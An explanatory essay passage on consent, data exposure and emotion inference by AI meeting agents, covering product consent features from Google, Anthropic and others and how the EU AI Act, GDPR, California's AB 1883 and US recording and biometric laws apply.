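Suppose eight people meet, and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to be recorded. The chance that all eight agree is only 43% (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). For a 90% chance that everyone agrees, each person would need a nearly 99% chance of agreeing.

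The 0.9 is invented, but it may not be far off. *AutoMeet* (2025), a study of AI-written minutes in automotive engineering, reports answers from 41 people on whether they would let software record their meetings to produce minutes if the recording were then deleted and used for nothing else. The average answer was 1.59 on a scale from 1 (yes) to 4 (no), with a standard deviation of 0.85. These figures imply that between 4 and 10 of the 41 leaned towards no, so 76% to 90% leaned towards yes. At those rates, everyone in a group of eight would lean towards yes between 11% and 44% of the time, even with a promise of deletion.

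Colleagues don't answer independently. They often share a view of recording, which makes unanimity more likely than this calculation suggests. They also copy each other, especially when the most senior person answers first, so if eight people click "agree", seven may just be going along with the first.

### Four rules for deciding

A group that can't count on everyone agreeing needs another way to decide. The table compares four rules for the same eight people, one of whom is the host.

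| Rule | Chance of a complete record | Chance that it includes someone who didn't agree |
|---|---|---|
| The host decides | 90% | 47% |
| A majority decides (at least five of eight) | 99.5% | 56% |
| Any one person can refuse | 43% | 0% |
| Record only those who agree | 43%, otherwise a partial record | 0% |

Letting the host decide is quick and makes it clear who is responsible, but the host often gains the most from the notes and may be everyone's boss. In this example, a majority vote overrules somebody more often than the host does, even though voting sounds fairer, because a single host sometimes says no and a majority almost never will. A show of hands also reveals who objected.

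If any one person can refuse to have a record made, nobody's words are kept against their will, but others may lose something they need, such as a transcript for a deaf participant or notes for someone who missed the meeting. The rule also does little for a person who is afraid to refuse. Letting people refuse privately would help, with the software announcing only that notes are off. This gives the objector some cover in a group of eight, though in a group of three the others can probably guess who it was.

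Recording only those who agree doesn't fully solve the problem of consent, because people repeat and respond to what others say. If Priya has refused and points out that a hotel has no step-free access, Tom may reply, "Priya's right about the access", which puts her point in the transcript. The gaps can also mislead an agent. If Priya has already corrected Tom's $40,000 figure, an agent that ignores her will correct him again. And when several people share a microphone, software has to analyse Priya's voice in order to exclude it.

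This rule works better for features that can process each person's speech separately, such as Google Meet's speech translation. Releasebot's *Google Meet Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements, says users choose whether the software translates their speech for others. A listener who gets no translation can still hear the original.

### What meeting products ask for

Most products notify participants and leave them to decide how to respond. Google Meet displays a notice before people join a call with AI notes switched on, and Google's *New user controls for Take notes for me* (2026) announced a more prominent version. Since November 2026, administrators have also been able to add their own policy text to the notice. Gangwar (2026), in *Google Meet combines recording, transcript, and note alerts into one badge*, reports that a single "Capturing" badge, shown during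 the call, is replacing the separate ones for recording, transcription and notes. One badge is easier to notice, but a participant who accepts notes and objects to video will have to hover over it to see which is running.

A participant who sees a notice can still only stay or leave. In May 2026, Google announced an option that lets administrators require participants on supported devices to actively agree before Gemini note-taking, recording or transcription begins (*Require explicit consent for Take Notes with Gemini, recordings, and transcripts*, 2026). Someone who joins a call where one of these features is already on consents by clicking "Join". If a feature starts later, participants choose "Continue" or "Leave".

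A second setting determines what happens after a refusal. According to Google's *Manage participant consent for Meet features*, administrators can either make anyone who refuses leave the meeting, or let that person stay and stop the capture for everyone. The second option is close to the rule that any one person can refuse, but only members of the organisation can stop the capture, and only when host controls are off (Google, *Record a video meeting*).

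It is unclear how many organisations can use the option. Google paused the rollout on 17 June 2026 to improve the feature and expected to resume within weeks, but the rollout is still listed as paused in its announcement. Releasebot's collection has no entry for a restart between 12 October and 23 November. Google's help pages nevertheless include instructions for turning the option on.

Google leaves its consent requirement off unless an administrator enables it. In July 2026, it introduced a setting that takes notes automatically in meetings of three or more people (Google, 2026). The setting is on by default for two of its business plans, with effect no earlier than 21 September, and off by default for its larger Enterprise customers. Individual users can override it, but a small company on either of those business plans that changes nothing will get automatic notes and no request for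 consent.

Google has also made it easier to keep out software that nobody invited. In March 2026, it split requests to join a meeting into two queues (Google, 2026). The second contains connections that need "a closer look", and Google suggests denying them, though the host can let anyone in. Google's announcement doesn't mention bots, but most of them end up in the second queue, according to Rieu's *Admitting the Bot in Google Meet*, a help page from the notetaker company Claap. In the same month, Microsoft announced a feature to identify external bots that join Teams meetings. These checks protect the host from unexpected bots, but they don't give the other participants a say about an agent that the host wants.

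By default, Claude Meetings stays out of calls with outside guests and leaves if one joins later, according to Sugue. An administrator can switch this off, in which case Claude posts a notice in the chat but doesn't reply there, and the guests' comments go into the notes and transcript. Blake (2026) adds in *Claude Meetings Brings Live AI Help to Google Meet* that the page with these records stays within the organisation. Guests may therefore be unable to check how Claude has transcribed or summarised their words.

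The default protects guests better than employees, although guests usually find it easier to object. Anthropic tells customers to get everyone's agreement before they add Claude or set it to join automatically, but Claude won't leave if an employee objects without saying so. People can pause it or remove it from a call. Pausing could be useful when a budget meeting turns to somebody's health or pay, because agreement given at the start may not cover subjects that nobody expected.

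Other software leaves even the notice to its user. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run themselves, and its *Google Meet plugin* documentation states, "There is no automatic consent announcement." The plugin can hold a spoken conversation, or join silently and collect the text of Meet's captions. It appears in the call under the account or guest name that its user has set up, which need not reveal that it is an AI. Collecting captions presumably doesn't trigger Meet's capture badge, since the browser is only reading text from the screen. A user who reads the documentation will at least know that telling the others is up to them.

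Some notetakers automate the announcement. Granola's *Google Meet setup (Admin Guide)* explains how administrators on its Enterprise plan can enforce a chat message across their organisation, while customers on cheaper plans set it up for themselves. Software that captures sound on a participant's own computer does not need to be admitted to the meeting, so an admission queue cannot replace these messages.

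According to *Discard a meeting recording as a Guest*, Ovida, another service that records meetings, lets a guest discard the recording as soon as the meeting ends, and then deletes it without processing it. By then the guest knows what everyone has said, so the decision is better informed than one made at the start. But this can't work for a live agent, which has to process the conversation to contribute to it.

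### Where a remark can end up

Suppose Priya says, "I don't think anyone upstairs has read this budget," in a Google Meet call with recording and AI notes switched on. Meet saves the video to the organiser's online storage, adds a link to the calendar event, and automatically gives access to participants from the same organisation. If continuous meeting chat is off, Meet also saves what people type during the recording.

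Since October 2026, Meet has also been able to post a recap in the meeting's group chat, with decisions, tasks and links to the notes, recording and transcript. Google presents the recap as a way for colleagues who missed the meeting to catch up. Any participant can delete it from the chat, but the notes remain in a separate document. The host can prevent the recap by restricting the notes to hosts and co-hosts. Meet can also draft a follow-up email from the discussion, and once somebody sends it, the contents are in other people's inboxes.

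Priya was speaking to five people whose reactions she could judge. Managers who didn't hear the laugh that followed may also read the record. If the summary shortens her remark to "Priya said management had not read the budget", her complaint will read as an accusation.

Employers can set up recording for a whole workforce. According to Fireflies' *Team Settings*, administrators of the notetaker can have it automatically join and record members' calendar events, and can control who has access. The person who decides to record may therefore not be in the meeting. A manager could search months of transcripts for the people who most often question deadlines, and so evaluate people who had agreed, at most, to notes.

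Decisions' *Manage Teams recording and transcript access for meeting chat guests* warns that outside guests added to a Teams meeting chat often keep access to what is posted there later, including the transcript, the recap and follow-up messages. Staff may keep talking in the chat, forgetting that a supplier can still read it.

Vendors may want recordings or transcripts to train their models. The customer's contract normally determines whether they can use them, and most participants have never read it. A vendor's promise about data use may also cover only one feature. For instance, Google states that it doesn't store voice data from speech translation or train models on it, but that statement doesn't cover notes or recordings. Once a company has trained a model on a conversation, deleting the transcript doesn't remove the conversation's influence on the model.

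A transcript can also leak word for word, and in a lawsuit the other side may be able to demand it through discovery, the process by which each side obtains relevant documents. If nobody records the meeting, an intruder finds nothing and a court has to rely on what people remember. A transcript can help employees as well as harm them. It might prove that a manager promised a promotion or made a threat. It might also contain "fifteen" where the speaker said "fifty", and if the company kept no audio, the speaker can't prove the mistake.

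### Why an inferred emotion is different

Everything discussed so far began as something a person said, typed or showed on a screen. If an agent adds "Priya: frustrated" to the record, it adds a claim that Priya never made, about feelings she may have chosen to keep out of her words. Her consent to a transcript covers a copy of what she disclosed, which is much narrower than consent to conclusions about things she kept to herself.

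The claim may also be false, and deleting the video early can make it harder to challenge. If the company deletes the video after a week but keeps the label for a year, Priya can no longer use the video to show that she was squinting at a spreadsheet.

Labels become more revealing, or more misleading, as they accumulate. With the hypothetical distress detector described earlier, someone who was never distressed would collect about six false flags in an hour-long meeting (10% of 60 checks), and nearly 300 over 48 weekly meetings. A manager might read these flags as a sign of poor mental health. Accurate labels could be just as intrusive if they showed, for example, that Priya is tense only when a particular colleague is on the call.

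A company can label participants' emotions long after the meeting. Quan and colleagues found that a language model given only text could estimate moderately well how pleasant people felt. Any stored transcript could therefore be used to infer emotions, even one from a product without that feature.

### Do people speak less freely?

People have an obvious reason to hold back if others may replay or search their words. Recent evidence suggests that they do, but it is mostly self-reported. When asked in the *AutoMeet* survey for reasons against recording meetings, 12 people cited the protection of personal, sensitive or confidential information, the most common answer. Four described a vaguer discomfort, and another four worried about deliberate misuse outside the original context. These answers show why somebody might keep quiet, but not whether anyone did.

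Chen and colleagues studied an agent that intervenes and found that people feared being singled out. That fear could also make people less confident about sharing ideas, though a silent notetaker might worry them less. Some of the Google staff whom Qadri and colleagues interviewed moved sensitive matters to chats without the agent. But that agent commented on people's tone, so the interviews can't separate the effect of recording from the effect of criticism.

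The experiments on group decisions can't settle the matter either. Alsobay, Córdova and their colleagues analysed what people wrote in every group, including those without a facilitator, so they had no unrecorded groups for comparison. Researchers could test the question directly by giving groups a hidden-profile task and telling only half the groups that their employer will receive a transcript. They would still need some record of the other half, such as a questionnaire afterwards about which facts came up.

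Even a small drop in people's willingness to speak could matter when a decision depends on several of them doing so. In the earlier hotel example, suppose each of the three colleagues had a 40% chance of mentioning the fact that only they knew. All three facts would come up in 6.4% of discussions (0.4³). If recording reduced each person's chance to 30%, the figure would fall to 2.7% (0.3³). Even a careful record would leave out the most important facts if nobody mentioned them.

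### Three ways to limit the exposure

An agent can process speech on a participant's own device, so that the sound never reaches a vendor. This reduces the risk of a leak from the vendor's servers and prevents the vendor from training on the recording. It may be practical for some tasks, since Jarvis needed only a fairly small model. But an agent that searches the web still has to send out queries, which can reveal the subject of the meeting. Local processing also doesn't protect the other participants from the device's owner. If Tom's laptop transcribes the call, it holds Priya's words, and she has no easy way to verify what the software does with them.

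Keeping records for less time reduces how much can leak at once. Google's *Turn Meet recording on or off for your organization* gives three months as the default retention period for Meet recordings. A team that records a weekly meeting would have about 13 recordings in storage at any time, compared with one if it deleted them after a week. The *AutoMeet* results suggest that a promise of deletion makes recording acceptable to most people, although the survey didn't ask about recording without that promise. But the promise has to cover every copy, because deleting a video does not delete the notes, the emailed summary or a sentence somebody pasted into another document. A live agent can also embarrass someone, or report their feelings to the chair, during the meeting, before anything is deleted.

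The third option is to ask separately about emotion inference, so that nobody has to accept it to get the notes. This makes sense because the two requests are so different that people would probably answer them differently. If each of eight people agreed to notes with probability 0.9 but to emotion inference with probability 0.5, all eight would agree to emotion inference only 0.4% of the time. Unanimity is less necessary for emotion inference, because software can leave one person out of it more cleanly than out of a transcript.

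Asking separately for consent to emotion inference does not remove this pressure from a boss, and a refusal may look like a sign of unhappiness. If the unhappiest people refuse, a reading based on the rest will make the group seem happier than it is. The software should therefore leave emotion inference off for each person until they turn it on, and should not show the host who has done so. Someone could still run an old transcript through another model, so consent to the transcript has to come with a limit on what anyone may later infer from it.

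## What the law permits

The EU's AI Act bans software that infers emotions from faces or voices in the workplace, even if each person separately consents to it. California has passed its own ban, which starts in January 2027. Most other American law that affects meeting agents concerns recordings and voice data, not emotion.

### The EU ban, condition by condition

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits selling or using AI "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). They bind both the vendor and the employer. A large company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

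*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission understands each condition. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The Commission interprets "emotion" broadly in the Act's ban on inferring emotions. A vendor can't avoid the ban by reporting an "angry attitude" instead of anger. The Commission's examples of prohibited uses include measuring employees' boredom and students' interest and attention, so an "engagement score" would probably count as inferring an emotion. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, because the Act treats them as physical states. An agent may also detect and report a frown or a raised voice, as long as nobody uses it to infer an emotion such as anger.

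AffectiveSpotlight, which showed presenters their most expressive listeners, is harder to classify. It chose faces partly by treating a furrowed brow as possible confusion, which may count as an inference even though presenters never saw that interpretation.

**Biometric data.** The Commission reads the ban as covering only systems that infer emotions from biometric data. Article 5(1)(f) doesn't state this condition. The Commission takes it from the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system", so that the ban matches the Act's other rules on emotion. The Act defines biometric data as personal data that results from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. This includes data about a person's face, voice, posture and way of typing, but not the content of written text. The ban therefore covers an agent that infers annoyance from Priya's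 typing rhythm, but not one that infers it from the words of her chat message.

A court could narrow or widen the ban. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, data is biometric only if it makes it possible to uniquely identify someone or confirms their identity. The Commission says the AI Act has no such requirement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* objects that one of the Act's own recitals calls for interpreting the term in the light of the GDPR. If a court agreed, software that analyses a face but can't identify the person could escape the ban. A court could also decide that the ban covers written text, because the article itself makes no exception for it.

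**Work or education.** A workplace is any physical or virtual space where people do tasks for an employer or another organisation, so Priya is at work even if she joins from her kitchen. The Commission extends this to contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants. Education includes vocational and continuing training. The ban covers a language app that infers emotions if a school requires learners to use it, but not if they choose it for themselves.

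The ban protects workers and students, not customers. A call centre may track whether callers are angry, but not whether its own staff are. It is less clear whether the ban applies to sales calls between companies, because the customer is also an employee. The Commission's examples, which involve people such as callers and shoppers, don't settle this.

The Commission interprets the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses must involve a certified medical device. General monitoring of stress or well-being doesn't qualify, and neither does software for detecting burnout or depression at work. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not preventing theft or fraud. An employer might monitor the stress of people who handle dangerous chemicals, but could not then use the data to assess their performance.

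As a medical example, the Commission would allow emotion recognition that assists autistic employees, and it adds that such systems could help people understand their colleagues' emotions. This seems to cover the private note to an autistic colleague imagined earlier. But ordinary meeting software isn't a certified medical device, so an employer can't safely assume the medical exception applies.

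### Video calls, training and group moods

The guidelines include an example very close to the imaginary conference call. In it, AI monitors the emotional tone of hybrid teams by inferring emotions from voices and images in their video calls. The European Commission considers such systems prohibited, even though it notes that they typically aim to foster social awareness and prevent conflict. Wanting to help Priya therefore does not entitle the chair to a reading of her emotions.

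The Commission allows emotion recognition for personal training. In its example, a call centre may use it to train staff if nobody responsible for personnel matters sees the results and the results cannot affect the trainee's assessment, promotion or working relationship. A private record of someone's own facial expressions, like the one in MeetingCoach, might qualify if its only purpose were training. A message to the chair almost certainly would not. Employers have reason to be careful about relying on this allowance, because it appears only in the guidelines. The article itself makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons.

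Reporting a group's mood instead of an individual's may not keep a system from counting as emotion recognition either. The European Commission says that software measuring the general noise and mood at an airport or a concert does not infer the emotions of a particular person. But its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat a concert system as emotion recognition if it analyses individual faces and voices to determine the audience's mood. Meeting software that scores each participant and shows the chair only the average works in the same way. It would be easier to argue that a model rating the whole group's sound directly is not emotion recognition, though the hybrid-team example would still count against that argument.

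### When emotion is only a side function

The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers a system that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber. The vendor could argue that its product's purpose is transcription, whereas the Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI "for the purpose of" identifying or inferring emotions or intentions. It could also cite the Commission's treatment of cameras used to detect aggression in a football crowd. These inevitably analyse some of the stadium's security staff too, but the Commission places the cameras outside the ban because they aren't aimed at employees, provided that the operator tries to avoid screening staff and makes sure that any staff who are screened face no adverse consequences.

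Other parts of the guidelines suggest that the ban would cover a transcriber that also labels people as frustrated. For example, a university may use eye tracking to catch cheating in an online exam, but the ban applies if the same software also detects anxiety. The stadium example doesn't fit a team meeting well, because in a meeting the employees are the people whose emotions the software infers. An employer that switches on the emotion feature would therefore probably break the law, even if it bought the product for the transcripts.

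The law is less clear about what a vendor may sell. In a footnote, the European Commission suggests that the ban may apply to a product entering the market if it is merely capable of inferring emotions. Taken literally, that could cover a general-purpose AI model that describes a speaker's mood from a recording when asked. A court might well reject such a broad interpretation, but a vendor can avoid the risk by removing the feature from products for European workplaces. Microsoft blocked Copilot in Teams from inferring emotions, which probably went further than the ban requires, since Copilot worked from words.

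### Outside work and school

Elsewhere, such as in a call with a consumer or an online support group, the Act permits emotion recognition from biometric data but classifies it as high-risk. High-risk systems must meet requirements that include risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. Under the European Commission's draft, judging customers' satisfaction from their voices is high-risk even if the company only wants statistics. The draft also treats a smartwatch that infers its owner's mood as high-risk, even if nobody else sees the result, so meeting software that privately shows participants their own emotions would be high-risk too.

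The 2026 amendments to the Act postponed these requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems of this kind, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The amendments didn't relax the workplace ban. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the additions to the list of prohibited practices cover AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The guidelines on high-risk systems may still change. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) notes that the Commission published the draft for consultation in May and expected to finish it before the requirements apply.

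The duty to tell people about emotion recognition took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. Article 50(3) requires whoever uses such a system to inform everyone exposed to it, no later than their first exposure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that the duty covers analysis of stored recordings as well as live analysis. The notice doesn't have to explain why the company wants the readings, though data protection law may require that. Giving notice doesn't make an otherwise illegal use legal, so an employer that gives notice is still bound by the workplace ban.

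A separate duty covers agents that don't infer emotions. Vendors must design any AI that interacts directly with people so that those people know it is AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission says an agent should also disclose on whose behalf it is acting. In its view, the design duty doesn't cover transcription tools, so a proactive agent has to identify itself but a simple notetaker doesn't. Calling the agent "Assistant" would not be enough, because the Commission considers that word ambiguous. An agent that joins as an ordinary guest under a human name, as OpenClaw's plugin can, would have to identify itself in some other way.

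Telling participants whom the agent acts for would also help with hidden steering, since they could at least ask what the chair or the company wanted from the meeting. But the duty doesn't cover the agent's instructions.

### Budapest Bank and data protection law

The GDPR applied to emotion inference before the AI Act existed. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority ruled against Budapest Bank, which had used AI to analyse the voices of customers and employees for signs of emotion. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority found that the bank had breached several of the GDPR's main principles and ordered it to stop using voice analysis to detect emotions.

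The authority also said that a company must weigh its interests against its employees' and its customers' separately, because employees are in a subordinate position. Unlike a customer, an employee who hangs up because they dislike the bank's software may lose their job. The AI Act's ban rests on similar reasoning.

The authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, not biometric data, and still found the practice unlawful. This matters for an agent that uses only a transcript, which the AI Act's ban may not cover. A label such as "Priya: frustrated" is personal data whether it came from her face or her words, so the employer still needs a legal basis for creating and keeping it. Consent is a weak basis at work because regulators doubt that employees can refuse freely. The employer would probably have to show that its interest in the information outweighs Priya's interest in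 keeping her feelings private, and the decision suggests that this would be difficult.

### California's AB 1883

California's AB 1883 became law on 30 September 2026 as Chapter 853 of that year's statutes. The final text, published in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using an AI "workplace surveillance tool" on employees to recognise, infer or predict an individual's emotional state. The law also bans collecting neural data (measurements of nervous system activity).

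Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* explains that the law defines "surveillance tool" broadly, covering any system that collects employees' communications or behaviour by means other than direct observation by a person. A meeting agent that transcribes a call clearly fits this definition. The law doesn't require inferences to come from biometric data, so it appears to cover emotions inferred from words alone. It also makes no exception for employees who consent.

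A California State Assembly committee described the practices covered by an earlier draft as invasive and "scientifically questionable". That draft also restricted inferences from the way people walk and inferences about protected activities, but the final law omits both restrictions.

The final law is unclear about safety. Under one clause, the section doesn't stop an employer from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. This could mean that employers may infer emotions for safety reasons, or that they may use surveillance tools for safety or any other purpose as long as they don't infer emotions. The earlier draft clearly had the second meaning, since it allowed safety tools only if they made no such inferences. The legislature may have changed the wording to create a real exception, or the change may just be poor drafting.

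A second exception covers aircraft development and work on national security, military, space or defence products, but only where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with federal law or a binding federal contract. The law has no medical exception. An employer that gives an autistic employee software that infers colleagues' emotions would therefore have a better defence in the EU than in California.

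The penalty is up to $500 for each violation, but the law doesn't define how to count violations. Suppose an agent infers the emotions of six employees in 48 weekly meetings. The maximum penalty would be $3,000 if each employee counts once, $24,000 if each meeting counts once, and $144,000 if each employee counts separately in every meeting. Only the $144,000 penalty would worry a large company much, though a court can also award punitive damages and legal fees, and order the employer to stop.

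California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. Employees apparently can't sue under it themselves, because the bill's author removed that right in the Senate, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. But the text still refers to an employee recovering a penalty, so this is open to some argument.

AB 1883 gives no start date. California laws without one generally take effect on 1 January of the following year, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, a note from the law firm Wiley. For AB 1883, that means 1 January 2027.

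### Recordings and voiceprints

In the United States, recording a meeting with an AI agent can be illegal even if the agent doesn't infer emotions. Federal law generally allows people to record a conversation if one participant consents, so the host's agreement may be enough. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, and several other states have similar rules. If people stay on a call after a clear notice that software is recording it, a court may treat this as consent, which is much harder to infer if they got no notice.

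Justin Brewer sued the notetaking company Otter.ai in federal court in California in August 2025. He didn't have an Otter account but had joined a call with someone who did. He alleges that Otter's notetaker recorded him without his consent, that the company uses such recordings to train its software, and that it leaves its customers to get permission from everyone else on a call. The complaint doesn't establish that Otter broke the law.

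An important question in such cases is whether the vendor is a separate listener or just the host's equipment. Some California courts have reasoned that a software company that processes a conversation only for a customer is no more an eavesdropper than the maker of a tape recorder. Others have asked whether the company is capable of using the conversation for its own purposes, even if it doesn't. Training on recordings would count against a vendor under either test, but a promise not to train on them would protect it more under the first.

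Illinois also regulates biometric identifiers, including voiceprints and scans of face geometry. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act, a company must publish a policy on how long it keeps them, tell people in writing what it is collecting, and get a written release, which can be electronic. People can sue without showing harm beyond the violation, for $1,000 if it was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional. Since a 2024 amendment, repeatedly collecting the same identifier from the same person in the same way counts as one violation.

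In December 2025, Katelin Cruz sued Fireflies under this law in federal court in Illinois. Cruz alleges that its notetaker collected her voiceprint by analysing the voices of people in a meeting to tell them apart, although she had no account and had not signed a release. A vendor can argue that its software never made a voiceprint if it only separates "speaker 1" from "speaker 2" and then discards the measurements. That argument is much weaker if the software recognises the same person in later meetings. An agent that identifies speakers by the accounts they joined from doesn't need to analyse their voices to tell them apart.

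An employer that complies with both kinds of law can still violate a ban on inferring emotions. Even if everyone on the conference call agreed to be recorded and signed a release for their voiceprints, the employer would break AB 1883 if it used the recording to infer that Priya was frustrated.

### One agent in three forms

Suppose an employer wants an agent to tell the chair of a meeting when someone seems frustrated. One version analyses facial expressions, another analyses tone of voice, and a third analyses only the words in the transcript. No medical or safety exception applies.

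| | Face | Tone of voice | Transcript only |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU employer, its own staff | Banned | Banned | Outside the ban, according to the Commission; the GDPR still applies |
| EU company, consumers | Legal with notice if it meets the GDPR; high-risk rules from December 2027 | Same as for faces | No special rules on emotion; the GDPR still applies |
| California employer, its own staff, from January 2027 | Banned | Banned | Apparently banned |
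| California employer, customers only | AB 1883 doesn't seem to apply | Same as for faces | Same as for faces |

EU and California law differ mainly in how they treat employees' words. An employer in Dublin could have an agent infer frustration from a transcript without breaking the AI Act's ban, though it would need a convincing justification under the GDPR. From January, doing the same in San Francisco would probably break AB 1883. A company with staff in both places would find it simplest to switch the feature off everywhere.

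The EU's distinction doesn't match differences in accuracy. In the tests described earlier, words were sometimes a better guide than tone of voice, so the transcript version isn't always the most likely to misread people. All three versions could also reveal to a boss what an employee meant to keep private. There is still a case for treating words differently, because people choose their words more deliberately than their expressions, and almost any software that summarises a discussion has to interpret what the speakers mean.

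An agent that infers emotions from a transcript can still fall under the EU's ban. Some transcripts mark laughter, long pauses or a raised voice, and an agent that infers frustration from those marks is using characteristics of the voice, even though it receives them as text. Some newer models produce both the transcript and the summary directly from sound, so a vendor would have trouble showing that "frustrated" in a summary came only from the speaker's words.

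California's law doesn't define "emotional state", so its boundary is also uncertain. Microsoft's planned knowledge-gap feature for Facilitator will look for participants who ask questions or express uncertainty. If Tom says, "I'm not sure what last year's conference cost," the agent can supply the figure without inferring anything about his feelings. If it used the same sentence to report to the chair that Tom seemed confused or anxious, the employer would be much closer to a violation.
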